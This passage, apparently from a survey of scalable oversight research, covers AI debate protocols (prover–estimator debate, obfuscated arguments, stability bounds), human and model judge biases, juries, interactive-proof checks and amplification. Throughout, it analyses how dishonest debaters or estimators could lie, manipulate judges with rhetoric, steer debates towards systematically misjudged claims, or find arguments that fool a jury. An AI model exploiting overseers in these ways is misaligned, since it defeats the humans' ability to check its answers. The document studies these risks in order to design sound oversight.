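Amplification has the same weakness, because a person can split a question into subquestions that the helper models can't answer.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explores one defence. In the factoring case, the opponent could multiply two primes of its own and ask a fresh copy of the first debater about the product's factors. The fresh copy can't distinguish this number from the original, so if it confidently denies a factor in a range that contains one, the opponent can prove it wrong. However, this defence requires the opponent to create hard problems whose solutions it already knows. For some problems, such as the hash puzzles used in cryptography, creating a puzzle together with its solution is as hard as solving one.

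### Writing the whole argument out

Another way to avoid the problem is to give up recursion. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) introduced a scheme in which one debater writes out every step of the argument in a form that a person could check. The opponent points to one step, and a human judges only that step. The debater can't hide an error in an unexpanded subclaim because there are none.

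If the full argument takes $T$ steps, the honest debater needs time of order $T \log T$, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with $T$. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. However, someone must write down the complete argument, which in the example above means all one million small steps. For a large code change, it means documenting how and why every piece works, in enough detail to answer any reasonable objection in advance.

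The paper also covers human judgements that vary from person to person. Its guarantee then requires that a slight shift in the probability of each judgement shifts the probability of the final answer by at most $K$ times as much. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$. An average over many people's answers meets this requirement, but a test of whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not, because changing a single answer reverses the result. In prover–estimator debate, sensitivity to small errors also determines which true claims a debater can defend.

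### A debate about probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps recursion but no longer requires the opponent to find the flaw. One model, the *prover*, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the *estimator*, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. If the prover disputes any of these probabilities, it must specify which one and whether it is too high or too low.

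The rounds of a debate of depth $d$ are numbered from $d$ down to 0. The number $r < 1$ sets how fast the stakes rise.

1. The prover answers the question yes or no. The estimator gives the probability $p_d$ that the true answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no, and the prover earns $r^{d+1}$ if it matches the prover's answer.
2. In round $k$, the prover says whether the estimator's probability $p_k$ for the current claim is too low ($s_k = 1$), too high ($s_k = -1$) or about right ($s_k = 0$). It then splits the claim into $q$ subclaims, with a rule for combining their answers.
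3. The estimator gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking earlier draws into account. Random draws with these probabilities give each subclaim an answer, and the rule turns the answers into a verdict $v_k$, which is 1 for true and 0 for false.
4. The prover earns $r^k s_k (v_k - p_k)$.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. The estimator's probability for it becomes $p_{k-1}$.
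6. In round 0, a human judges the remaining claim directly, and this judgement serves as $v_0$.

The prover's total payoff, which the estimator loses, is

$$R = r^{d+1}\,\mathbf{1}[\text{draw matches answer}] + \sum_{k=0}^{d} r^k s_k (v_k - p_k).$$

Before round 0, these payments test whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose it gives a claim a probability of 0.9, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability of only 0.6. A prover that called 0.9 too high earns $0.3\,r^k$ on average, and one that called it too low loses the same amount. Only the last round compares the estimator's probabilities with a human judgement.

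### Why the estimator can afford not to know

The factoring example shows how this defeats an obfuscated argument. To keep the numbers small, suppose there are 248,832 possible factors ($12^5$), exactly one is real, and neither player has any idea which. The prover claims there is no factor. It splits the possibilities into 12 ranges and claims each contains no factor, then does the same with one of those ranges, and so on for five rounds.

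The estimator has run the primality test, so it gives the top claim a probability of zero. In each of its draws, exactly one of the 12 ranges contains the factor, and all 12 are equally likely. Each range is therefore empty with probability 11/12, but all 12 are never empty at once, so the estimator is consistent. Whichever range the prover picks, the estimator divides that range's 1/12 chance of containing the factor evenly among its parts. By the last round, it assigns probability $1 - 1/248{,}832$ to the claim that the single remaining candidate is not a factor.

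The prover can say that this is too low. It will then win 1/248,832 in almost every debate, but once in 248,832 debates it will have happened to choose the real factor and will lose nearly 1, so its average gain is zero. To do better, it would need to know something about where the factor is.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the estimator has a defence of this kind against every prover, including provers whose arguments have a less convenient structure. The estimator's probabilities need only be *indistinguishable* from the truth, not correct. This means that no test the prover could run would, on average over many questions, tell answers drawn from those probabilities apart from the true answers.

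The proof builds such probabilities step by step. The estimator starts by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test based on the prover's abilities can still tell the estimator's answers from the true ones, the estimator shifts its probabilities to remove that difference, and the process repeats. A standard result about gradient descent limits how many corrections this takes, and each one adds only a few calls to the prover. The estimator therefore needs more computation than the prover, but it doesn't need to solve the hard subproblems.

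However, nobody can run this procedure, because each correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not how to train one.

### How far errors spread

A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against an honest prover. It could admit that each subclaim is probably true but insist that there is a mistake somewhere. Whether this succeeds depends on how much small errors about the subclaims can undermine the conclusion.

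Let $z^*$ be the list of true answers to the $q$ subclaims, and let $M$ be the rule that combines answers into a verdict. The argument is *ρ-stable* if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every way of drawing answers $z$ at random in which each individual answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$,

$$P[M(z) \ne M(z^*)] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

Suppose an argument rests on 12 studies, eight of which support its conclusion, and the conclusion follows if more than half do. To overturn it, an estimator must misreport at least two of the eight together, since two errors leave a tie. If it misreports each study with a probability of 1%, it makes 0.08 errors on average among the eight. Each overturned conclusion requires at least two errors, so this can happen at most 4% of the time. The estimator can reach that limit by choosing a random pair of supporting studies 4% of the time and misreporting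 both. So $\rho = 4$, and the same holds for any number of studies if two thirds support the conclusion and overturning it requires misreporting a sixth of the total.

Now suppose all 12 subclaims are true and the conclusion requires all of them, so one error overturns it. An estimator that never makes two errors at once can be wrong about each subclaim 1% of the time and about the conclusion 12% of the time. For a conjunction of $q$ true claims, $\rho = q$. The claim that a code change is safe because each of its 40 files is safe has $\rho = 40$. By contrast, if exactly one file has a bug, the claim that at least one file has a bug has $\rho = 1$, because only an error about that file overturns it.

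The size of the majority also matters. If all 12 studies support the conclusion, six have to change and $\rho = 2$. If only seven support it, one change is enough and $\rho = 7$.

This definition corrects a mistake in an earlier version of the paper, which limited how wrong the estimator could be about each subclaim given the answers drawn so far. That rule prevents errors from clustering. Under it, an estimator with a 1% error rate could overturn the eight-to-four majority only about 0.3% of the time, since two errors would have to coincide almost by chance. But an estimator's errors can be arranged to occur together, which raises the figure to 4%. The old definition therefore made some arguments look much safer than they were and led to an error in the main theorem. Chen, Li and Xun, three of the paper's authors, found the error and fixed it by limiting the estimator's overall error rate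 on each subclaim instead.

The change also affects how a prover can make an argument more stable. Under the old definition, Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that the prover could do this by backing each human judgement with many independent pieces of evidence and taking a majority vote. Under the new one, this can make a conjunction less stable. Suppose each of the 12 subclaims rests on a majority of three pieces of evidence. The estimator can misreport a random pair of them 1.5% of the time while keeping its error rate for each piece at 1%. If it does this to one subclaim at a time, it can overturn the conclusion 18% of the time instead of 12%. To lower $\rho$, the prover needs evidence that bears directly on the conclusion, so that no single subclaim is indispensable. For a code change, this evidence could be many tests of the whole program.

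### What the theorems guarantee

The stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so $r = 1/\rho$. To see why, let $e_k$ be the estimator's error about the claim in round $k$, and suppose the prover is honest and always picks the subclaim about which the estimator is most wrong. An estimator that lies about the original question saves $r^{d+1} e_d$ at the start. In each later round, stability limits the error in the verdict to $\rho e_{k-1}$, so the estimator gains at most $r^k(\rho e_{k-1} - e_k)$. In the last round the human judgement costs it $e_0$. Since $r\rho = 1$, almost everything cancels, and the estimator's total gain is at most

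$$r^{d+1}e_d + \sum_{k=1}^{d} r^k(\rho e_{k-1} - e_k) - e_0 = -(r^d - r^{d+1})\,e_d.$$

This is never positive, so lying has no benefit. The estimator can reduce its error by a factor of $\rho$ each round, but the stakes grow by the same factor.

This calculation gives the first theorem, *completeness*. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument is ρ-stable at every level, then an honest prover earns at least

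$$E[R] \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

against any estimator, however powerful.

The second theorem, *soundness*, covers every prover, honest or not. For any prover and any margin $\eta > 0$, there is an estimator of limited size that keeps the prover's average payoff over a set of questions to

$$E[R] \le \frac{P[\text{prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta.$$

A prover that is wrong on a tenth of the questions therefore loses about a tenth of the payoff a fully honest prover could earn.

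Together, the two theorems give a result about equilibrium. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that earns it the most when the other player, the follower, gives its best response. In an $\alpha$-approximate version, neither player could gain more than $\alpha$ by choosing differently. The prover has to lead here because the proof builds the estimator from calls to a prover that is already fixed.

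Suppose that the prover can make stable arguments with answerable subclaims on all but a small share $\delta$ of questions, and that $\eta$ and $\alpha$ are at most $\delta/\rho^{d+1}$. Then in every such equilibrium,

$$P[\text{prover's answer is correct}] > 1 - 5\delta.$$

An honest prover would earn nearly $1/\rho^{d+1}$, while one that was wrong more often than this would earn noticeably less, so it would have a reason to change.

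Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the payoffs favour correct answers on average over many debates, not that a judge can tell from a single debate who was right. Their equilibrium theorem also doesn't prove that training reaches the equilibrium. As a step towards it, they recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover.

### The price of depth

The honest prover's guaranteed payoff shrinks quickly as debates get deeper. With $\rho = 4$, each additional level divides it by four. At a depth of 5, it is $1/4^6 = 1/4{,}096$, while the payoff from the final round alone can be as high as 1.

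The estimator's cost rises at the same time. Its size in the soundness theorem is of order

$$\frac{q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2}{\eta^2},$$

where $n$ is the length of the question. To make the prover notice that it is wrong on a tenth of the questions, $\eta$ must be below a tenth of 1/4,096, which makes $1/\eta^2$ about 1.7 billion. The table compares four arguments with 12 subclaims per round and a depth of 5. The last column shows how the factor $1/\eta^2$ grows if $\eta$ stays at the same fraction of the honest payoff.

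| Shape of the argument | $\rho$ | Guaranteed payoff of an honest prover | Estimator's cost relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, all 12 in favour | 2 | 1/64 | 1 |
| Majority, 8 of 12 in favour | 4 | 1/4,096 | 4,096 |
| Majority, 7 of 12 in favour | 7 | 1/117,649 | 3.4 million |
| All 12 must be true | 12 | 1/2,985,984 | 2.2 billion |

The upper limit on the estimator's size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, because the estimator has to represent every combination of answers. With 12 subclaims, $2^{3q}$ is about 69 billion. These figures are upper limits from a proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether an estimator has to be so large. A much smaller trained network might be enough. Still, the theorem is reassuring in practice only for arguments with few subclaims per round, few rounds and a low $\rho$.

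For such arguments, the protocol can still do much better than a judge who checks one final claim at random. Five rounds of 12 subclaims produce 248,832 final claims. If all of them had to be true, $\rho^5$ would also be 248,832, and the protocol would do no better than that judge. With eight-to-four majorities at every level, $\rho^5$ is only 1,024.

Small payoffs are also hard to measure. To check whether training had worked, a developer could compare the prover's average payoff with the guaranteed one. At $\rho = 4$ and depth 5, the average payoffs of a prover that is always right and one that is wrong a tenth of the time may differ by only 1/40,960 per debate. Suppose the estimator correctly assigns a probability of 0.1% to the last claim being false. Chance in the final round then gives the payoff a standard deviation of about 0.03. The developer would need about 1.7 million debates,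 each with its own final verdict, to reduce the standard error to the size of the difference.

The human judge in the last round also has to detect very small lies. An estimator that denies a true claim outright can reduce its error to 1/1,024 by the time the human judges the final claim. A judge who is wrong about one final claim in 1,000 introduces an error of about the same size, but the theorems treat the judge's verdicts as the truth.

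### True claims that the protocol rejects

Suppose a developer sets $r = 1/4$, but the honest prover has only a conjunctive argument, in which each of five levels requires 12 subclaims to be true. The estimator can use the same tactic as in the factoring example. It gives the true claim a probability of zero, says that one of the 12 subclaims is false, and spreads its doubt evenly at each level. Its probabilities are all consistent, so the prover can catch it only in the last round, where the estimator's error is 1/248,832. The prover earns only that amount, instead of the 1/4,096 it would have earned from an honest estimator, so the estimator gains by lying.

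The estimator gives the same probabilities whether the prover makes an honest but unstable argument or a dishonest, obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano had pointed out that a judge can't tell these two cases apart. Prover–estimator debate deals with this by rewarding neither.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that instability makes the protocol less useful but not less safe, because completeness requires a stable argument, while soundness holds for any argument, however unstable or obfuscated. If the argument for a code change depends on all 40 files being perfect, the protocol may reject a good change, but a prover can't use this kind of argument to get a bad change accepted on average. An honest prover needs only one stable argument, and training gives it an incentive to look for one because unstable arguments receive less reward.

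Safety here means only that soundness limits what a dishonest prover can earn if the estimator plays well. It doesn't make the prover honest on questions where honesty also earns almost nothing. On those questions, the payoffs give the developer little information, and the model may keep habits from earlier training. How much this matters depends on how many important claims have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. Stable arguments seem much more likely for scientific questions with many independent studies than for security, where one overlooked weakness can make a whole system unsafe.

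The estimator also needs access to the prover's knowledge. The proof lets the estimator use the prover's abilities at every step, which in practice suggests training both from the same model. If only the prover could locate the real factor, it could avoid it every time and make a small net gain from a false claim.

### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game, using questions about long passages from the QuALITY reading test. The top claim was that a particular answer was correct. In each run, both players started as copies of the same model, which had 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters. Larger commercial models replaced the human judge, checking each final claim several times and taking a majority vote.

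After every iteration, the estimator learned from the judge's labels for the subclaims. Its loss was the Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the label. The prover learned after every fifth iteration, using GRPO with a KL penalty. Its rewards encouraged it to expose the estimator's mistakes and to reach correct answers.

Neither player changed much. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 0.6 with no clear upward trend. The prover's KL divergence from its starting point remained almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. With the larger models, the estimator's score still fluctuated widely and the prover's reward hovered near zero. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter run, the first subclaim didn't capture the original claim, and the next was barely related to the first. The estimator answered close to 0.5 at every level, even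 though it was given the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute this to an "incentive–optimization mismatch", in which the game may reward honesty at equilibrium while gradient-based training can't reach that equilibrium. They argue that the failure is structural and not just a result of small models. Incoherent subclaims make the judge's labels noisier, which makes the estimator worse, and a poor estimator gives the prover little to learn from.

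Their measurements don't settle this. The prover's reward did not rise over time, and the prover did not move away from its starting point. Both should have happened if it had converged, as the paper describes, to a degenerate strategy that exploits the estimator's weaknesses. The results fit a simpler explanation, that the prover barely learned. In the longest run the paper describes, with the 8-billion-parameter model, the prover received only 24 updates over 120 iterations.

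Guan and Hou concede most of the other limits. The models were small, the debates were shallow, nothing in training rewarded coherent subclaims, and no test involved a deliberately obfuscated argument. The training also departed from the protocol, since the estimator learned from labels rather than from the game's payoffs. The players also didn't meet the conditions of the theorems, which guarantee an honest prover nothing unless it can produce stable arguments whose subclaims it can answer. Kenton and colleagues used much more capable models, and their author and critic learned from an ordinary debate game.

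The theory gives stronger support to the worry about learnability. The procedure that constructs a good estimator needs answers that nobody has, and in deep debates an honest prover receives only slightly more reward than a dishonest one. A gradient estimated from a few thousand noisy debates could easily miss that difference. But depth can't explain this failure, because the debates were shallow and the difference should have been easier to detect. The players' poor understanding of the passages and the noise in the labels are more likely causes.

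Guan and Hou propose removing these obstacles one at a time. They would first use final claims that a program can check, such as whether a quotation appears in the passage, and measure how coherent the prover's subclaims are before any training. They would then train the estimator alone until its probabilities were reliable on new subclaims, and only then train both players. They would run the test with hidden flaws last. If the prover still didn't learn against a reliable estimator with clean labels, their explanation would be much more convincing.

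## Judges' errors that repetition does not remove

The theorems on prover–estimator debate treat the human's final verdict as the truth, but people misjudge even small claims. Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of them. If the errors are random, the judge would probably get the same claim right on a second look, so repeating the question or asking more people removes most of the errors. If the errors are *systematic*, meaning the judge always misjudges the same 1% of claims, repetition produces the same wrong verdicts.

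A one-off accuracy test can't distinguish these judges, since both score 99%. But debaters don't choose claims at random. The five-round debate in the earlier example can reach 248,832 final claims, and a judge with a 1% systematic error rate misjudges about 2,500 of them. A debater that has learned which claims these are can steer every debate towards one of them. If the errors are random, a debater can't learn which claims to aim for, because every claim has the same 1% chance of being misjudged. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue for this reason that a judge must be reliable on the worst claims a debater can reach, not just on average.

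Geoffrey Irving, one of the inventors of debate, has pointed out that human bias can make a scheme fail even when training works perfectly. If judges favour the wrong answer even when both sides argue as well as they can, training will lead to that answer.

### A biased listener changes the best advice

Suppose a model advises a person who is playing rock–paper–scissors for one point a game, and the person's score is the model's reward. If the person always follows the advice, the model should recommend each move a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. But if the person dislikes paper and plays rock instead a third of the time when told to play paper, the same advice leads them to play rock in four of every nine games on average, paper in two and scissors in three. An opponent who always plays paper then wins four of every nine games and loses three, so the person loses an average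 of a ninth of a point per game.

Let $r$, $p$ and $s$ be the shares of advice for rock, paper and scissors. The person plays rock with probability $r + p/3$, paper with probability $2p/3$ and scissors with probability $s$. Setting each of these probabilities to one third gives $r = 1/6$, $p = 1/2$ and $s = 1/3$, so the model should now say "paper" half the time. The listener's bias has moved the equilibrium, although nothing has gone wrong in training.

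In this case the model can compensate fully, although its advice can no longer be taken literally, but it can't compensate fully for a stronger bias. If the person plays rock with probability $b$ when told to play paper, the model has to say "paper" with probability $1/(3(1-b))$ for the person to play paper one third of the time. That alone makes the person play rock with probability $b/(3(1-b))$, which is more than one third when $b$ exceeds one half. At $b = 0.6$, even the best advice loses a fifteenth of a point per game.

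A debate has two AI advisers with opposing aims. Suppose the honest side wins 60% of the time when both argue plainly, and a manipulative style raises the chances of whoever uses it by ten percentage points. Each debater gains from the style whatever the other does, so both use it in equilibrium. If the effects cancel, the honest side still wins 60% of the time, but training has taught both models to manipulate. If the style instead helps only the false side, perhaps because it hides gaps in an argument, and adds 15 percentage points, the honest side wins only 45% of the time, so a model that can choose its side gets more reward by lying.

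### Rhetoric in front of human judges

Irving and Amanda Askell called in 2019 for experiments on how people judge adversarial arguments. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether rhetoric alone changes people's verdicts. The study used four detective stories with known solutions. One language model accused the culprit, and another accused the innocent suspect whom readers of a puzzle website had most often thought guilty. Each model spoke three times, to set out facts, argue its case and rebut the other. The judges read the debate but not the story.

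The researchers then rewrote one side's arguments and rebuttals to exploit a particular bias and left the other side's unchanged. The rewritten side relied on information it had introduced early (anchoring), used logical fallacies, added empty jargon or argued at greater length. This produced 64 manipulated debates alongside four plain ones. Each of 369 participants judged one debate and could earn a 50-cent bonus for picking the real culprit.

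The side that spoke first won 67% of the time when it was the manipulated side and 50% when its opponent was. Liu and colleagues estimate the average effect of manipulating one side as half of that difference, 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). Separate estimates for the four biases ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant.

Debaters' style influenced participants' judgments more than the truth did. Participants were right 63% of the time when the true accusation came first and 41% when it came second, an average of about 52%. A debater would therefore have gained about four percentage points by switching from the false side to the true one, compared with about nine from adopting a manipulative style.

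Liu and colleagues attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order, but the order never varied within a story. The true accusation came first in two stories and second in the other two, so the first speaker may have had the more plausible suspect each time.

Only 30% of participants could say which side had used the manipulation. The participants who could say chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, as some researchers have proposed for courts. But these findings are correlations, and careful readers might do better with or without a checklist.

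The size of the effect in training is uncertain. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it moved at least one of six language-model judges towards the manipulated side and moved none away, so 8.6 points may overstate what these styles achieve without such selection. But they selected for effects on models rather than people, and they told the debaters which tricks to use. A debater trained on thousands of human verdicts could look for much better tricks.

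### Debate against mistaken beliefs

Earlier experiments mostly avoided judges who already had an opinion. The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) began without strong views, so the study didn't test debate against confirmation bias. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* did recruit people with strong views on COVID-19 and climate change. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues chose scientific topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. About half of their 507 participants started with a false general belief, for example that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

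Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 wrote simultaneously, with three turns of up to 100 words each. Some participants then discussed the question in groups, either with other people or with two language models. The researchers also calculated what groups would have decided by voting. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each stage.

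| Procedure | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3 | 48.8 | – |
| Debate | 41.3 | 57.6 | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6 | 58.4 | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0 | 63.0 | 62.2 |
| Debate, then discussion with two models | 50.5 | 54.3 | 57.1 |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1 | 62.5 | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8 | 65.3 | – |

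Accuracy rose in every debate condition, and after correction for multiple tests the gain was significant for ordinary debate and for the two kinds of vote (p = 0.028 in each case). This is encouraging, but the main result is less secure than it looks. The debate group started at 41%, below chance, so people who guessed both times would also have moved towards 50%. After the session, the debate group was about nine points more accurate than the consultancy group. The percentages fit groups of 92 and 80 people, and at those sizes the difference is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

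Language models did worse as judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after. They also told it to change its mind if given good enough reasons, so some of these failures may reflect confusion about the instructions rather than resistance to the arguments.

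### Task or strategy?

The titles of the two human studies seem to contradict each other, but the studies mostly measure different things. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared debates that had the same evidence but different rhetoric, and didn't ask for a verdict beforehand or include a consultancy condition. Both could be right if debate helps people on average but a manipulative debater can reduce that benefit.

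Debater strategy accounts for the 8.6-point shift, since that is what Liu and colleagues varied. Carro and colleagues used the same model and rules for both debaters, so both sides shared any persuasive habits the model had. They also had the debaters write simultaneously and presented the arguments in both orders, which kept either side from consistently benefiting from its place in the order.

The task probably explains much of the difference in how useful the debates were. On a scientific question, an honest debater can supply a fact the judge didn't know, such as a fusion experiment's record. In the detective stories, both sides worked from the same fixed evidence, and the false suspect was chosen because many readers had found that suspect convincing. Still, final accuracy was about 52% in one study and 58% in the other, so the contrast is modest. Adding the manipulative styles to one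 side of the science debates would test whether new facts protect judges from rhetoric.

Both studies also prescribed much of what the debaters could argue. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines debate in a freer form. None of the debaters in the two human studies had trained against their judges, so neither study shows how long a benefit would last once debaters did.

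### When a judge follows its critic

A judge can also adopt systematic errors from the critic meant to help it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested five pairs of models on programming problems and abstract visual puzzles in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer, a second copy of it acted as critic, and the weaker model judged. The critic could agree with the answer.

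The researchers scored judges by *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores only 0.38 when 61% of answers are right. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached the correct verdict, to see whether it had worked through the problem or just summarised what the debaters wrote.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points of macro-F1) | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
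|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 122B and 35B | Programming | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss 120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5 35B and Qwen3 4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped in the top three pairs, where the critic told right answers from wrong ones better than the unaided judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims. (With a simpler prompt, the gain for the top pair fell to 7.3 points.) In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge checked less when a critic was present. The two conditions always held or failed together, so it is unclear from these five pairs whether either is enough alone. In earlier work from February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions,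 mainly because judges accepted plausible arguments when both debaters were wrong.

The high rates of checking may also be too favourable, since they cover only correct verdicts. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June update by the same team, reports results separately for cases in which the critic was right and cases in which it was wrong. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of answers it labelled correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder for the judge too, which explains some of the drop. But the team concluded that judges were probably "rubber stamping" the critic's view much of the time.

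The update added maths problems, and debate then beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. One of those gains is misleading, because consultancy lowered the judge's score and debate did not raise it. On maths, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the answer, 0.746 with debate and 0.682 with consultancy.

A judge that defers to a better critic makes fewer mistakes, but those that remain are the critic's. This may be acceptable when the critic is trying to be accurate, as it was here, but a critic trained to win has an incentive to mislead a judge that defers to it.

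### Juries

Voudouris and colleagues propose juries of varied judges as a remedy. An argument that fools one judge may not fool the others, but only if their blind spots differ.

The votes in the table above are weaker support than they look, because they reuse answers that people had already given individually. Single judges in that pool were right 61.3% of the time after the debate. Majority voting added only about one percentage point to that, and weighting votes by confidence added about four. Most of the improvement came from the debate, and discussion among the judges added nothing measurable.

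Judges' confidence was informative in these experiments. Of the 28% of judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, three quarters were correct. However, consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Weighting votes by confidence would give a debater in training an incentive to make judges confident.

Variety matters in panels of language models. Carro and colleagues gave some panel members a true belief and others a false one, then had them discuss each debate. In seven-member panels made up of different models with different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48%. Increasing the number of copies from three to seven didn't help, and forcing three copies to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

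In the uniform panels, judges in the minority tended to give in, and they did so more often when they were right. With three copies, 26% of minority judges who started with the true belief changed their answer, compared with 18% of those who started with the false one. In varied panels, minority judges gave in more often when they were wrong. The researchers changed models and personas together, so either could explain the reversal, and they did not test a simple vote in a varied panel.

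The debaters also did not adapt to the jury. Suppose each of three judges is independently fooled by 10% of false arguments. A random false argument then fools at least two of them only 2.8% of the time, but a debater that can try 100 such arguments has a 94% chance of finding one that does. A varied jury makes winning false arguments harder to find, which may slow judge hacking considerably, but those arguments still exist.

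### Checks with known error rates

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, September 2026) analyses a procedure in which a person judges a fixed claim by questioning a single model. Only specified checks count as evidence, not the judge's overall impression. The judge accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it at the first failed check or if time runs out.

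Each round needs two error bounds. The number $q$ is the highest probability that a false claim passes the check when the person carries it out correctly, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly. In the worst case, every botched check passes a false claim, so the probability of a pass is at most

$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

The person keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, multiplies it by $1/\bar q$ after each pass, and accepts the claim when the score reaches $1/\delta$. If the claim is false, the chance of a pass is at most $\bar q$, so the expected score never rises above 1. Because the score is also never negative, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ and the person accepts the false claim is at most $\delta$, even if the model adapts its answers during the conversation.

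True claims must also pass every round. If the model answers adequately with probability at least $a$, a true claim passes $n$ rounds with probability at least $(ac)^n$. More rounds therefore protect better against false claims but give true ones more chances to fail.

Checking a matrix multiplication is a favorable case for the procedure. The person multiplies both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compares the results, instead of redoing the calculation. A wrong product passes this test at most half the time. With $q = 0.5$ and $a = c = 0.99$, five checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 90% of the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a person who redoes the whole multiplication with the same total effort gets it right only 93.8% of the time, and so does not meet a 5% limit on false acceptance. Those reliability figures come from assumptions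 about mental effort, not measurements.

The code change is much less suitable. If one of 40 files is unsafe and the reviewer picks a file at random each time, $q$ is 39/40. With $c = 0.95$, the reviewer needs 125 passed checks to bring false acceptance below 5%. Even if the model always answers adequately, the guaranteed chance of accepting a safe change is only 0.2%. A check is useful only if it is likely to reveal an error wherever the error is, as the matrix test is.

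The reviewer may also follow up on suspicious answers, as long as some checks remain random. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the checks are random and each catches a false claim with probability at least $\rho$, then $q = 1 - \lambda\rho$ is a safe value even if the other checks catch nothing.

These bounds account for systematic error only if $c$ holds for the most misleading answer the model can give. Suppose a reviewer does the matrix check correctly 99% of the time after honest answers, but a persuasive model can reduce this to 50%. A false claim could then pass all five checks 24% of the time, instead of 3.3%. Measuring $c$ therefore requires an experiment in which a model tries to make people do the check incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues used a second language model as the reviewer in their simulations, so their results don't estimate $c$ for people.

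## Amplification and chains of overseers

A developer who discovers that a panel of judges shares a blind spot can look for other judges. This is harder with amplification, because the model that learns from the judge in one round becomes part of the judge in the next. A mistake that nobody catches can therefore persist through every later round.

### The procedure and its ideal

Let $H$ be the person who splits up the questions and $A_k$ the model of generation $k$. $H$ answers each question with copies of $A_k$ as helpers, and the developer trains $A_{k+1}$ to give the same answers directly. $A_{k+1}$ then becomes the next helper. $H$ stays the same, so any improvement comes from better helpers. Suppose $A_1$ learned from $H$ alone and each model learns to imitate its training answers perfectly. Then $A_2$ answers as $H$ would after consulting copies of $H$, and $A_3$ answers as $H$ would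 after consulting copies who can each consult further copies. With five subquestions per question, $A_{11}$ answers as a hierarchy of about 12 million copies of $H$ would. The limit of this process is a fixed point of amplification, which Paul Christiano, who devised the scheme, calls *HCH*, for "humans consulting HCH".

A real model falls short of this ideal even if training goes well. Harth gives the example of chess, which HCH could play perfectly by searching through every continuation. A trained model has to answer quickly, so it can match HCH only on problems with a shortcut.

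The argument for safety is by induction. Suppose $H$ and $A_k$ are both trustworthy. Then $A_{k+1}$ is trustworthy if $H$ gives trustworthy answers with help from $A_k$, and if a model trained to copy those answers is also trustworthy. The same reasoning applies to $A_{k+2}$. Both conditions have to hold in every generation or, as in recursive reward modelling, any errors have to stay bounded.

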